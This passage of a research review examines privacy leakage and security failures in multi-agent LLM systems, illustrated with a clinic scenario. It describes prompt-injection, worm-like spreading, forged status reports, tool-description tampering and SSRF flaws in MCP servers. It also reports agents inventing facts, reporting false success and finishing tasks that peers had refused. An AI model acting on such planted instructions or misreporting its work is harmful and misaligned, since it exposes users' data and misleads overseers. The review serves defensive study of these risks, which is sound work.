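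They also built an interceptor, a program that checks each message and memory entry and masks any field outside the channel's allowed set. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Agents completed 73.9% of tasks, down from 78.6%, mostly because some lost data they needed. In another 50 scenarios, blocking all sharing of sensitive data reduced completion to between 35% and 65%.

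The interceptor had a list, written by experts, of the fields that each task needed. A real clinic would have to write such a list for every kind of request or trust a model to work it out, and mistakes in the list would cause leaks or failed tasks.

Masking also leaves clues. If the interceptor removed the word "depression" but left the name of the patient's psychiatrist, the messaging agent could still infer the diagnosis. *MNC* (2026) reports that a reader can still infer a good deal when redaction and access rules are applied to individual facts. It proposes that agents send only a statement sufficient for the task, tied to a purpose and a recipient. One version of this method used 23.1% fewer tokens than unrestricted sharing, which can also save money, but a version that delegated more of the work used 25.8% more.

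### Do newer models share less?

The five models in the AgentLeak experiment date from 2024, and newer ones might leak less. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested eight later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, on more than 300 scenarios. In some, agents working for the same person had to cooperate, for example when a health agent helped a social agent plan a hike for someone in chemotherapy. Without privacy instructions, these agents revealed or hinted at 40% to 67% of the facts that one agent should have kept from the others. When agents of different people talked, the range was 14% to 29%. Every model leaked at least twice as much between agents of the same person as between agents of different people.

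Instructions were of limited help. Wang and Jiang gave the agents approved vague phrases, such as "has some health considerations". The agents disclosed fewer facts outright, but they began to mention health in conversations where they would otherwise have left it out. In talks between different people's agents, the total number of full and partial leaks rose. If the insurer has no reason to ask about Maria Lind's mental health, it learns more from a vague phrase about it than from no mention at all.

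*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, in 265 scenarios where colleagues share one agent system. Each fact has one label for whether the task needs it and another for who may see it. Every task can be solved without revealing anything improper, and the agents had clear instructions to protect privacy.

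A single agent with access to everything passed on an average of 36.8% of the facts it should have left out. Teams in which each agent started with only its own user's data passed on an average of 26.4% with a coordinator and 19.0% without one. Fable 5.1 passed on 40.3% as a single agent and 11.4% in a team without a coordinator. But that team gathered only 67.5% of the facts it needed, compared with 98.7% for the single agent, and completed 71.1% of tasks correctly, compared with 83.3%.

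In AgentLeak, by contrast, a second agent increased total exposure. The percentages are not directly comparable, since Gupta and colleagues count facts and El Yagoubi and colleagues count runs. More importantly, the agents in AgentLeak tended to exchange the full context of a task, whereas each agent in the newer experiment had to ask for information it did not hold. This suggests that dividing the work protects data only if the designer also divides access to the data. At the clinic, if the records agent returned two dates instead of a chart, the coordinator would have only those dates to paste.

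Shared memory can undo this protection. Gupta and colleagues gave a team of agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol both private and shared memory. The agents then improperly shared fewer facts in messages, partly because they sent fewer messages. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agents or memory rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

The same model almost never passed on personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2% when it worked as a single agent), but it passed on 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact. To schedule a meeting, for instance, an agent needs to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that she is seeing a doctor. Withholding such a detail is harder than spotting a secret, because the model has to separate it from the useful fact in the same sentence.

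### When the other agent works for someone else

An agent that deals with another company may need its own firm's secrets to do its job. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that needs its firm's stock levels and price limits to bargain with suppliers' agents. Narrower access would make it a worse negotiator, but if it hints that stock is low or a deadline is tight, the suppliers' agents could raise their prices.

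Many researchers in this area use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information. For example, a patient expects her doctor, but not a bank's loan officer, to know her diagnosis. Sharing the same fact can therefore violate privacy in one message but not in another.

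*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, each with its own user and secrets. None of the agents was an attacker. GPT-5 revealed or hinted at 35.1% of the private facts when it had to work out for itself which ones were sensitive, and 25.0% when it was given an explicit list of secrets and penalties for revealing them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 56.0% and 50.7%. Most of these leaks were hints rather than full disclosures.

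The agents in Juneja and colleagues' experiment gained little from sharing private data. Without the explicit list, GPT-5's agents all agreed on a proposal in only 5.3% of negotiations, and Claude Opus 4.1's agents never did. The researchers made the secrets relevant to each deal so that agents could not ignore them, so the results are a better guide to hard bargaining than to routine requests like the clinic's.

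The other agent may also ask for more than it needs. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) paired a user's assistant with a service provider's agent that requested unnecessary details and gave plausible reasons. The assistant had access to the user's emails, finances and medical history, and had to plan a trip, buy a home or choose insurance. Across 611 such requests, GPT-5 disclosed the targeted detail in 84.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 72.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 37.9%, but it also completed less of each plan.

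The insurance results are the closest to the clinic's situation. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed the requested health details in 96.2% of insurance cases but in 50.0% of property cases. Health is a normal topic for an insurer, so a request for too much health information looks ordinary. Gomaa and colleagues found that the assistants did not check whether the provider needed the information, and often gave exact details when a general statement would have been enough. For example, an assistant could tell a property agent that the buyers need a guest room without saying whose parents visit or how often.

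An agent that shares less information can still fail. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents a joint task and explicit confidentiality rules. The pairs completed the task and kept the rules in 54.3% of cases when GPT-5.1 started the conversation, and in 30.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. About three quarters of the worst privacy scores occurred within an agent's first three turns. In other conversations, the agents were so vague that their partners kept asking for clarification.

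Park and colleagues also traced 41% of the task failures in their sample to invented details. An agent that could not reveal a fact sometimes made one up instead of saying it was confidential. For Maria Lind, this might be worse than a leak, because an insurer could refuse her scan over treatment dates that the messaging agent had invented.

Longer conversations create more opportunities to leak. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found that leakage rose by up to three times when conversations grew from one turn to six. The study tested only models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, and found far lower rates than the insurance and property tests did. The model that supplied the most necessary facts leaked 4.7% of the private facts it should have withheld. The rates were lower partly because Sharma and colleagues checked every private fact in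 a user's profile, while Gomaa and colleagues counted successful requests for particular facts.

None of these rates measures how much a leak harms the user. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) offers a way to measure this in bargaining. The opposing agent follows a fixed policy, so researchers can replay a negotiation with and without the revealing sentence and compare the results. The difference is the exact loss from the disclosure if the user's agent also follows fixed rules, but only an estimate if that agent is a language model, which may behave differently the second time. A similar test for the clinic would be harder to design, since much of the harm from a disclosed diagnosis can't be measured in money.

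One promising defence, tested in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025), is a filter that reduces the detail in the user's data before the assistant sees it. It turns a home address into "departing from the Paris area", and a list of medicines into a food allergy when the task is only to arrange meals. Together with a second filter for incoming messages, it reduced GPT-5's leak rate on the same 611 requests from 84% to 10%, and the quality of the plans stayed the same or improved. The filter follows rules that a model derives from sample conversations, so each new domain needs its own samples.

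This result is much better than what Gupta and colleagues found when they tested two existing privacy filters on single agents. Both filters cut improper disclosures to about 6%, but the agents then gathered less than 78% of the facts they needed. Without a filter, each of the eight general-purpose models gathered at least 90%. The filter of Abdelnabi and colleagues had rules made for three well-defined kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

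Removing detail in advance would work for the clinic, where the messaging agent never needs the full chart. But the purchasing agent must know its real price limit to bargain, so for that case *Agent-Native Applications* proposes a check on each outgoing message. The check would cover who will receive the message, whether it contains restricted facts, and whether it makes a binding commitment. It could allow more in messages to a long-term partner than in messages to a supplier the firm has just found.

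## How can one agent's message mislead another?

The messages through which agents overshare can also carry harmful requests. Suppose the clinic's coordinator receives a message in the records agent's name, asking it to send Maria Lind's full chart to a second address. The message could be forged, meaning someone else wrote it, changed it or sent an old one again. It could also be authentic but tainted, meaning the records agent wrote it only because someone planted a line in the physiotherapist's letter. The coordinator can't tell these cases apart from the wording, and each takes a different check to catch.

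### Forged messages

A receiver accepts a forged message when it skips a check on the message itself, or on the directory where it looked up the other agent.

| What is false | At the clinic | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| The sender | Another program writes to the coordinator under the records agent's name | Who sent the message |
| The content | A request for two treatment dates turns into a request for the whole chart on its way | Whether anybody changed the text |
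| The age | The messaging agent receives a copy of last month's instruction to release a chart | Whether the message is new and belongs to this task |
| The directory entry | The directory lists an impostor's address under the insurer's name | Who published the entry, and whether they may speak for the insurer |

OWASP groups these failures under ASI07, and signatures with replay protection can prevent most of them. Checking each message can still miss one that never arrives. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, in which an intermediary manipulates messages without taking over any agent. The intermediary can also leave out a warning or change the order of messages. If it dropped the records agent's note about opening the wrong patient's chart, every message that reached the coordinator would still have a valid signature.

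Saved permissions, like messages, can become outdated. Agents in OpenClaw, a framework with file, web and messaging tools, may trust one another because of an earlier approval. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that an expired approval can be mistaken for a current one.

A false sender name can also fool people. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes chat screens that take each agent's name from a field sent with the message. A compromised agent can put a trusted agent's name in that field, and the person watching the screen sees the harmful advice under that name.

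### Authentic messages from a misled sender

A tainted message passes all four checks in the table. The records agent signs its request, nobody changes it, and it arrives at once from the right address. To catch it, the coordinator would need its provenance, a record of where data came from and what went into it. Here the record would lead back to an outside letter. A signature is no substitute for this record because, as *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) puts it, authenticity "cannot stand in for a dependency that was never recorded". Semantic validation might also catch the message, since approval for a knee scan does not require a second address.

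In the best-known experiments on misleading messages, the messages are tainted rather than forged. The agents are honest, and the attacker controls only some text that one of them reads.

### Orchestrators that believe status reports

Agents send one another results and status reports, such as an error message or a note that a step is complete. An orchestrator uses these reports to decide which agent acts next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested what happens when a file or web page imitates such a report. The agent that opened the file or page relayed the false report, and the orchestrator responded by having another agent run the attacker's code. The systems did not check whether a report came from the tool or from the content that the tool had opened.

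The tests covered three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, close to their default settings. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, although CrewAI ran only with the OpenAI models. There were five set-ups because AutoGen offers several ways to choose the next agent. Each variant of the attack ran ten times.

A malicious web page got the systems to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of attempts on average, depending on the set-up. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's results for single models. For example, when AutoGen's agents took turns in a fixed order, the four models had rates between 60% and 100%, but the reported average is 58%. The rates for single models also varied far more than the averages, from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o mini in that AutoGen set-up.

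When a user openly asked for harmful code to run, systems built on GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When the web page was used instead, they ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts. Older prompt injection templates almost never worked. A request to repair an error looks like ordinary work, so an agent trained to refuse harmful requests may not recognise it as harmful.

Even when an agent noticed the danger, the system sometimes carried on. In one run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should execute it. A third agent then executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent put a warning in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which relied on that report and ordered the code to run.

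### Requests from a peer agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model will do something for another agent that it would refuse to do for a person. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in agents that could use a computer's command line. A request to install a harmful program came from the user, a document the agent looked up, or a second agent that had read such a document.

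| Source of the request | Models that ran the program at least once |
|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 |
| Document | 15 of 18 |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 |

The 100% figure overstates the evidence for the researchers' conclusion that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Only Llama 4 refused the user and then obeyed the peer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document but obeyed both the user and the peer, so they were hardly stricter with people than with agents. The researchers also counted a model as vulnerable if just one of up to 18 attempts succeeded, so the figure doesn't distinguish a model that nearly always obeyed from one that obeyed once.

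Besides the sender, the wording and the receiving agent's role also changed. The user's version of the request contained wording meant to pressure the model, while the peer passed on a bare command to an agent whose only job was to carry out its colleague's commands. Either difference could explain why that agent complied. A cleaner test would send the same words to the same agent and change only the sender's name.

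An agent's role may well affect how easily another agent can mislead it. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) paired agents of higher and lower status and found that the lower-status agents were more likely to comply with unsafe requests. A worker agent has lower status than its orchestrator by design.

### A harmless question that exposes restricted data

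The agents in both experiments could run almost any code. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studied a more restricted system that resembles the clinic's. An orchestrator delegated tasks to a database agent and an agent that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when a user with the right privileges made the request.

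The attacker had no privileged access but had placed text in the public table. When a privileged user asked a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in, the database agent read the planted text along with the answer. It then fetched the private numbers, and the orchestrator had the email agent send them to the attacker. The access control worked as designed, because a privileged user was logged in. It did not check whether that user had asked for the private data, and nothing checked whether the email address belonged to anyone the company knew.

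Naik and colleagues tested each of five models 3,000 times, using ten planted texts in two versions, five harmless questions and three sizes of database. The table shows the average number of questions it took to produce one leak.

| Model | Attacker knew the database's layout | Attacker did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
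| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Hiding the layout helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the planted text as suspicious, but it still leaked data once every 78 to 500 questions in a variant without the email agent, where the attacker wanted the private data copied into the public table. The researchers suspect that the model's training had made it wary of strange email addresses in particular.

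They also calculate that a leak rate of one in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that every employee has the right privileges and asks one question a day that happens to retrieve the planted text. Few companies give all their staff access to social security numbers, so a real leak would probably take longer, though the attacker would not have to do anything in the meantime.

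### Do newer models trust other agents less?

The models in these three studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones follow planted text much less often. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran five newer models on them, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions with rebuilt versions of 12 public prompt injection exploits. The researchers later reran eight of the exploits, in some cases adding product details that the reports had left out. Five of the eight worked on GPT-4.1 mini, the model that leaked most in OMNI-LEAK, while between zero and four worked on each newer model. The system in OMNI-LEAK would therefore probably leak less often with today's models.

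Agents have become better at resisting planted text, but this has not made groups of agents safe. Wang and colleagues compared each rebuilt incident with a copy that lacked only the suspected cause. In seven of nine incidents with multiple agents, the suspected cause led to significantly more harm. Some of these incidents did not involve a misleading message from a peer, so the result does not directly measure trust.

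In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models pairs of nearly identical requests, one from a person and one from a user who claimed to be an AI agent. The models refused the claimed agent more often. The odds of a refusal were about twice as high for requests to gain power or take it from somebody else, and 1.43 times as high for other sensitive requests. Martorell and colleagues point out that this gives agents an incentive to pose as humans, which would make a reliable check on the sender more valuable.

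This is evidence against the idea that models trust any AI more than a person. But the tests used single chat messages without tools, and the models answered without a reasoning step. An unknown agent asking for help in a chat is also very different from an orchestrator assigning a task to its own worker. Models seem to have become warier of planted text, and they are warier of self-declared agents than of people, but neither finding shows that a worker would question its orchestrator.

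### How realistic are the laboratory set-ups?

The experiments helped the attacker in some ways. Lupinacci and colleagues gave their agents a command line with an ordinary user's full rights and deliberately kept the safety instructions short. In OMNI-LEAK, the email agent could write to any address without approval, and the planted text was already in the database. Naik and colleagues leave open how it would get there, though they suggest a customer's complaint might be enough.

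Permissive settings are also common outside the laboratory. Triedman and colleagues changed the frameworks' defaults as little as they could, so their results apply to developers who make similarly few changes. Lupinacci and colleagues cite production systems and popular open-source projects that give agents full command-line access.

The attack's success depended on what the agent's tool could do. In one test, three of the models had a tool that could only check whether another computer was reachable. When the harmful request came through a peer, all three agents took the computer's address from the message and ignored the rest, so the attack failed. With a tool that had more powerful options, the attack succeeded on all three models again.

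Requiring a person's approval can also prevent harm. Wang and colleagues added a simulated user who approved only actions that the task called for, and none of their five models caused harm in those sessions. But GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks in them, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. Unlike a real person, a simulated user never gets tired or distracted. The clinic's receptionist might approve the second address while on the phone with a patient, because the request came from the records agent.

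The public record suggests that researchers study these attacks far more often than companies suffer from them. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, prompt injection accounts for 76 of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, but only 2 of 72 incidents with real-world harm. Its true share of harmful incidents could be higher, because a successful attack may leave no visible sign. When Lupinacci and colleagues tested attacks through documents and peer agents, every system that ran the harmful program also answered the user's question correctly.

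### How one message reaches many agents

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) is an early study of instructions that spread from agent to agent. The planted text was an instruction to carry out a task and repeat the text to the next agent. In a chain of agents, the attack's success depended on how much of the message history each agent could read. When every agent saw the complete history, the text could reach later agents even if one in the middle ignored it. When each agent saw only part of the history, from the agents before it, a single agent that did not pass the text on stopped the spread, and the success rate was about 20% lower.

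In simulated towns, GPT-4o agents met in random pairs to talk. Text planted in one agent spread to all ten agents in a town after about five rounds of conversation, and to all 50 in a larger town after about eleven. The spread depended on a weakness in the agents' memory. A model rated how important each memory was, and the planted text could influence its own rating. Without that influence, the text died out after about three rounds.

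Later studies tested working software instead of simulated towns. AgentWorm, a test on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw in an isolated network, used messages whose text could get into the file an agent loads when it starts, because nothing checked who was allowed to write to that file. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack succeeded from start to finish in 63% of trials across five models. Once in the file, the text survived every restart the researchers tried.

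One agent can mislead another without sending it a message. In *CARI* (2026), an instruction passed through five coding agents in a row, although each started afresh and shared only a file that the previous agent had created. This happened with all three models tested, which shows that such spread is possible but not how often it would occur. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes spread through ordinary documents that people ask their assistants to read and write. A company that inspects only the messages between its agents would miss both kinds of spread.

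A personal assistant can also be misled in a group chat, because it may assume that every message comes from its owner. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes this assumption as reasonable when only one person uses the assistant. In a group chat, however, the assistant also reads text from people who have no authority over it.

An agent's position in the network also matters. An orchestrator talks to all the other agents, so a false claim it accepts can reach all of them in one step. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested networks of six agents in which an attacker argued for a wrong answer. In one case, the agent at the hub was the first honest agent to adopt that answer. The coordinator is the hub at the clinic, and if it wrongly accepted that Maria Lind's policy had expired, the messaging agent would have no other source to correct the error.

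### When does a second agent catch the error?

A second agent can catch a problem only if it sees signs of it. Naik and colleagues used their most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the orchestrator and their most vulnerable one, GPT-4.1 mini, for the agents below it. The system leaked on one in every 6 to 16 questions, even though Claude Sonnet 4 alone had withstood the same attacks. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted text, which removed the suspicious wording before the orchestrator read the message. With the roles reversed, most versions of the test produced no leaks. The clinic's agent that reads outside letters therefore needs the strongest protection, even if its job looks like simple clerical work.

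Paraphrasing can also weaken an attack. In the AgentWorm tests, instructions that agents passed on only in their own words lost some of their meaning and lasted about three steps on average. Those that spread through links or add-on software lasted more than four, in tests that stopped at five. So rewording can hide an instruction from the next agent and still leave enough of it to do harm.

Naik and colleagues found mixed results when they added an orchestrator to supervise a database agent. GPT-4.1 leaked once in 167 to 250 questions when the agent worked alone, but once in 42 to 63 with the orchestrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less often with the orchestrator. The orchestrator used the same model as the agent and had no independent information about what the user's question required.

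Telling an agent who wrote a message does little by itself to prevent attacks. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, which reduced successful attacks by only 5%. When they also marked the text from other agents with a special symbol, none of their attacks succeeded. They wrote these attacks by hand and say automatically generated ones might get through.

When one agent refuses a harmful request, the system also has to keep that request from spreading to other agents. In Triedman and colleagues' experiments, other agents sometimes completed what one had refused. With AgentWorm, a filter could keep an agent from running a harmful command, but the agent still stored the text and passed it on. If the clinic's messaging agent refuses to write to the second address, the coordinator should stop and ask the receptionist rather than look for another agent to send the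 chart.

Checks between agents can supply information the receiving agent lacks. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) places a program between the agents that treats each new claim as untrusted until it matches an earlier confirmed claim or evidence from a designated tool. The program can stop both honest mistakes and an attacker's claims, since both travel through the same messages. For example, the program could check the supposed expiry of Maria Lind's policy against the insurer's records before the coordinator cancels her scan.

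*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. Four defences together reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The defences combined signatures with provenance tracking, so the result does not show how well signatures would work alone.

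## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

Most publicly known failures of deployed agents are flaws that researchers found, reported to the owners and later published. Cases with confirmed victims are much rarer. One of the best documented sets of reports, which became news in October 2026, concerns MCP servers that sent requests to addresses they had not properly checked.

### How server-side request forgery works

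Suppose the clinic gives its records agent an MCP server that fetches documents from web addresses, because some practices send referral letters as links. The clinic's payroll system runs on the same internal network, so the server can open it even though a stranger on the internet cannot. If a line in a letter leads the agent to put the payroll system's address in a tool call, the server may fetch the payroll page and return it to the agent.

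In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an outsider causes a server to send a request that the outsider could not send directly. The server is a confused deputy that misuses the authority it has from its position inside the network. The danger is greater on a rented cloud machine, which can often obtain its own credentials from an internal address, because a server that fetches them could reveal them to the outsider.

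Checking the text of an address is not enough. In DNS rebinding, a domain name may lead to a harmless machine when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects a moment later. A permitted website can also redirect the server to a different address.

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, covered these problems in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The document recommends that a server check the numerical address when it connects and again after every redirect. It also explains that MCP servers are vulnerable because they treat the inputs to a tool call as coming from an authorised host that has vetted them, but a language model writes those inputs, and anything the model has read can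 influence it.

### The October 2026 reports

As of June, Mohiuddin had tested his scanning tool only on servers built for the purpose, and his draft left tests on real servers for later. By October he had results from real software. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws Mohiuddin had found: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Much of the article relies on Mohiuddin's own account, but Google's case also has an official record.

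Versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, software that gives agents access to databases and web services, had a flaw. The toolbox cleaned its inputs, but the part that sent web requests followed any redirect and did not check the target's IP address. Google's fix added protection against DNS rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked addresses.

The official record, Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), credits Mohiuddin and rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 (high). An attacker would need no account and no action by a user. The score is lower than it would otherwise be because nobody had reported an exploit. sec-certs' *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists the same flaw as medium severity. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US national vulnerability database, showed Google's rating at publication but none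 from NIST.

Severity ratings estimate how much damage a flaw could do, whether or not anyone has exploited it. On 31 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own assessment to Google's record. It judged that attackers could automate an attack and that the technical impact could be total, but it listed exploitation as "none", so there were no known victims at that date.

JPMorgan's flaw was in an open-source server for searching documentation. One of the server's two tools for fetching content accepted only addresses on an approved list, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so the flaw was not in the original code. According to Mohiuddin, who describes the flaw as medium severity, the bank confirmed it and deployed a fix.

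Weaviate's fix restricted one module's settings so that the module could contact only Google's service addresses. DINUM's flaw was in the official MCP server for France's open-data platform, which fetched web addresses that others had supplied. Mohiuddin also said that five US federal MCP servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had open findings in early October. An open finding is a known problem that has not yet been fixed, and is not evidence that anyone has stolen veterans' data.

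### Other servers with the same flaw

Other researchers have found SSRF in widely used agent software. *Otto Support*, an article by the security company Bishop Fox, describes three cases, and IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes a fourth. Terraform, in the last row, is a tool for managing cloud infrastructure.

| Software | Missing check | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-atlassian, which connects agents to Atlassian's workplace tools | Whether the caller may choose the destination, and who the caller is | Credentials and other files on a developer's computer |
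| Microsoft's MarkItDown server, which converts documents | Whether an address is internal | Cloud credentials and local files |
| OpenClaw's plugin downloader | Where a redirect leads | Internal servers |
| Terraform's MCP server | Whether the caller may choose the destination, in one of the places where a caller could supply it | The server's own access token |

The mcp-atlassian case was the most serious of the four. The software had more than four million downloads when researchers disclosed an SSRF flaw in it in February 2026. They combined it with a second flaw, in how the server saved attachments, and showed that someone on the same network could run code on a developer's computer without logging in. The SSRF flaw was rated 8.2 and the second 9.1. Version 0.17.0 added a list of permitted domains.

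MarkItDown's server does not support authentication, so the recommended fix is to run it where only programs on the same computer can reach it. Terraform's developers fixed their server in version 1.1.0. Like JPMorgan's team, they had written the right check but did not apply it to one route, so a reviewer who looked only for an address check would have approved both servers.

### Is this a new kind of flaw?

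In May 2026, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural. He predicted that, if so, teams with no code or owner in common would all make the same mistake. After the five fixes, he wrote that his May argument was no longer a guess.

The prediction came true, but it also follows from the opposing view, because unrelated teams were making this mistake in ordinary web applications long before MCP existed. Bishop Fox calls SSRF and a related credential problem "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists SSRF under "Traditional Web Vulnerabilities". Akamai, a network security company, likewise found only common types of flaw in the three MCP database servers it examined, although one flaw had the maximum rating of 10. A better test of Mohiuddin's argument would compare MCP servers with ordinary web services that also fetch addresses.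 If the MCP servers had the flaw more often, something about agents would have to explain the difference.

There are reasons to expect such a difference. Bishop Fox, though sceptical, describes these flaws as natural by-products of systems whose core job is to retrieve data and call other services. Different people can also exploit the flaw. In an ordinary web application, an attacker usually has to send the harmful address to the application. According to Google's record, "a malicious data-driven prompt" could supply it instead, so an attacker who can't reach the server might only need to write something that the agent will read, such as the physiotherapist's letter in the clinic example.

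Mohiuddin's draft describes a further scenario, which it calls Protocol Pivoting. Planted text causes an agent to call an internal service over MCP, then delegate a task over A2A to a second agent. The second agent inherits the trust placed in the first and negotiates with an outside company in the first agent's name. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, calls this a new class of attack and argues that each protocol's security model assumes the protocol operates alone. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) separately argues that existing security frameworks don't cover the point where software translates between two protocols.

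The five fixes are weak evidence for this larger claim because SSRF lies within a single server, and an attacker can exploit it without a second agent or protocol. Laboratory work gives the claim more support. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* argues that messages between agents create routes for planted text that defences at the system's edge cannot detect. Even so, a case from a deployed system in which an attacker crossed from MCP to A2A would be far more convincing than another server with SSRF.

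Whether a fault lies in the protocol or in individual servers affects who should repair it. A protocol fault might need one change by the maintainers, while a fault in individual servers needs a change by every developer. OX Security and Anthropic, which created MCP, disagreed on this point in April 2026. American Banker's *Unpatched AI flaw poses risk to banking sector* reports that OX found an architectural flaw in MCP's default set-up for servers on the user's own machine, which could let attackers run code there. Anthropic declined to patch it.

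Mohiuddin's June draft warned that some MCP servers answered requests before the opening handshake was complete and so skipped access checks. The July 2026 version of MCP has no handshake, which removes that problem for every server that adopts it. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the new version also requires OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting programs limited access. But OAuth does not prevent SSRF, because it controls who may call a server and not where the server then sends its own requests. The clinic's records agent could have valid access and still pass on a harmful address.

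The new version also creates work for developers. According to SC Media's summary of its analysis, Akamai warned that a request's header and body might not match. A gateway that reads only the header could then approve one tool while the server runs another.

SSRF is an old flaw, and developers can fix it in agents with the known remedy. Agents make it easier to exploit, because the address in a call may come from a document that nobody at the company wrote.

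### Planted text in real products

In other cases, the servers worked as designed, but planted text misled the agent. Aim Labs disclosed the best-known example, EchoLeak, in June 2025. An email from outside a company could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to the company's messages and documents, send out private data without the user clicking anything. The system did not keep text from outside emails separate from the internal data Copilot was using. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

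Invariant Labs, an agent security company, demonstrated a similar problem with GitHub's MCP server in May 2025. A stranger's comment on a public software project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish details from them in the public one. The agent's token gave it access to both, and nothing checked whether the agent was about to publish private data. A patch to the server could not solve this because the server had carried out permitted requests. Invariant Labs recommended that an agent work with only one project per session.

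Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* mentions demonstrations in which an attacker manipulated a connected chatbot through a shared Google Drive file. As with EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send the victim something and did not need access to the victim's account.

### Tools that changed after approval

A tool's description can also mislead an agent. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs. In it, a user had connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to a second server that supposedly offered a random fact each day. The second server later changed its tool description, and the new text led the agent to send the user's message history to a stranger through the legitimate WhatsApp tool.

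Nothing compared the new description with the one the user had first seen, or stopped one server's description from affecting how the agent used another server's tool. Asking the user for permission helped little because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) describes a related weakness, in which a malicious server can influence an agent before the agent calls any of that server's tools. This is possible because the model has to read the tool descriptions before it can choose a tool.

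A warning whenever a server changes would catch the first problem but also produce many false alarms. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the public registry of MCP servers, found that 41% of servers had published more than one version, even though the registry's oldest version record was only eleven months old. Most updates are presumably harmless, and a user who sees a warning for each one may soon approve them all without reading the warnings.

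Five months after the WhatsApp demonstration, a malicious server turned up in actual use. CloudSEK, a security vendor, describes postmark-mcp, a software package that let agents send email, as the first confirmed malicious MCP server in the wild. Koi Security, which reported it in September 2025, found that a new version secretly sent a copy of every message to the package's author. The tool otherwise worked normally. At the clinic, the insurer would have received the approval request as usual, and the package's author would have received a copy.

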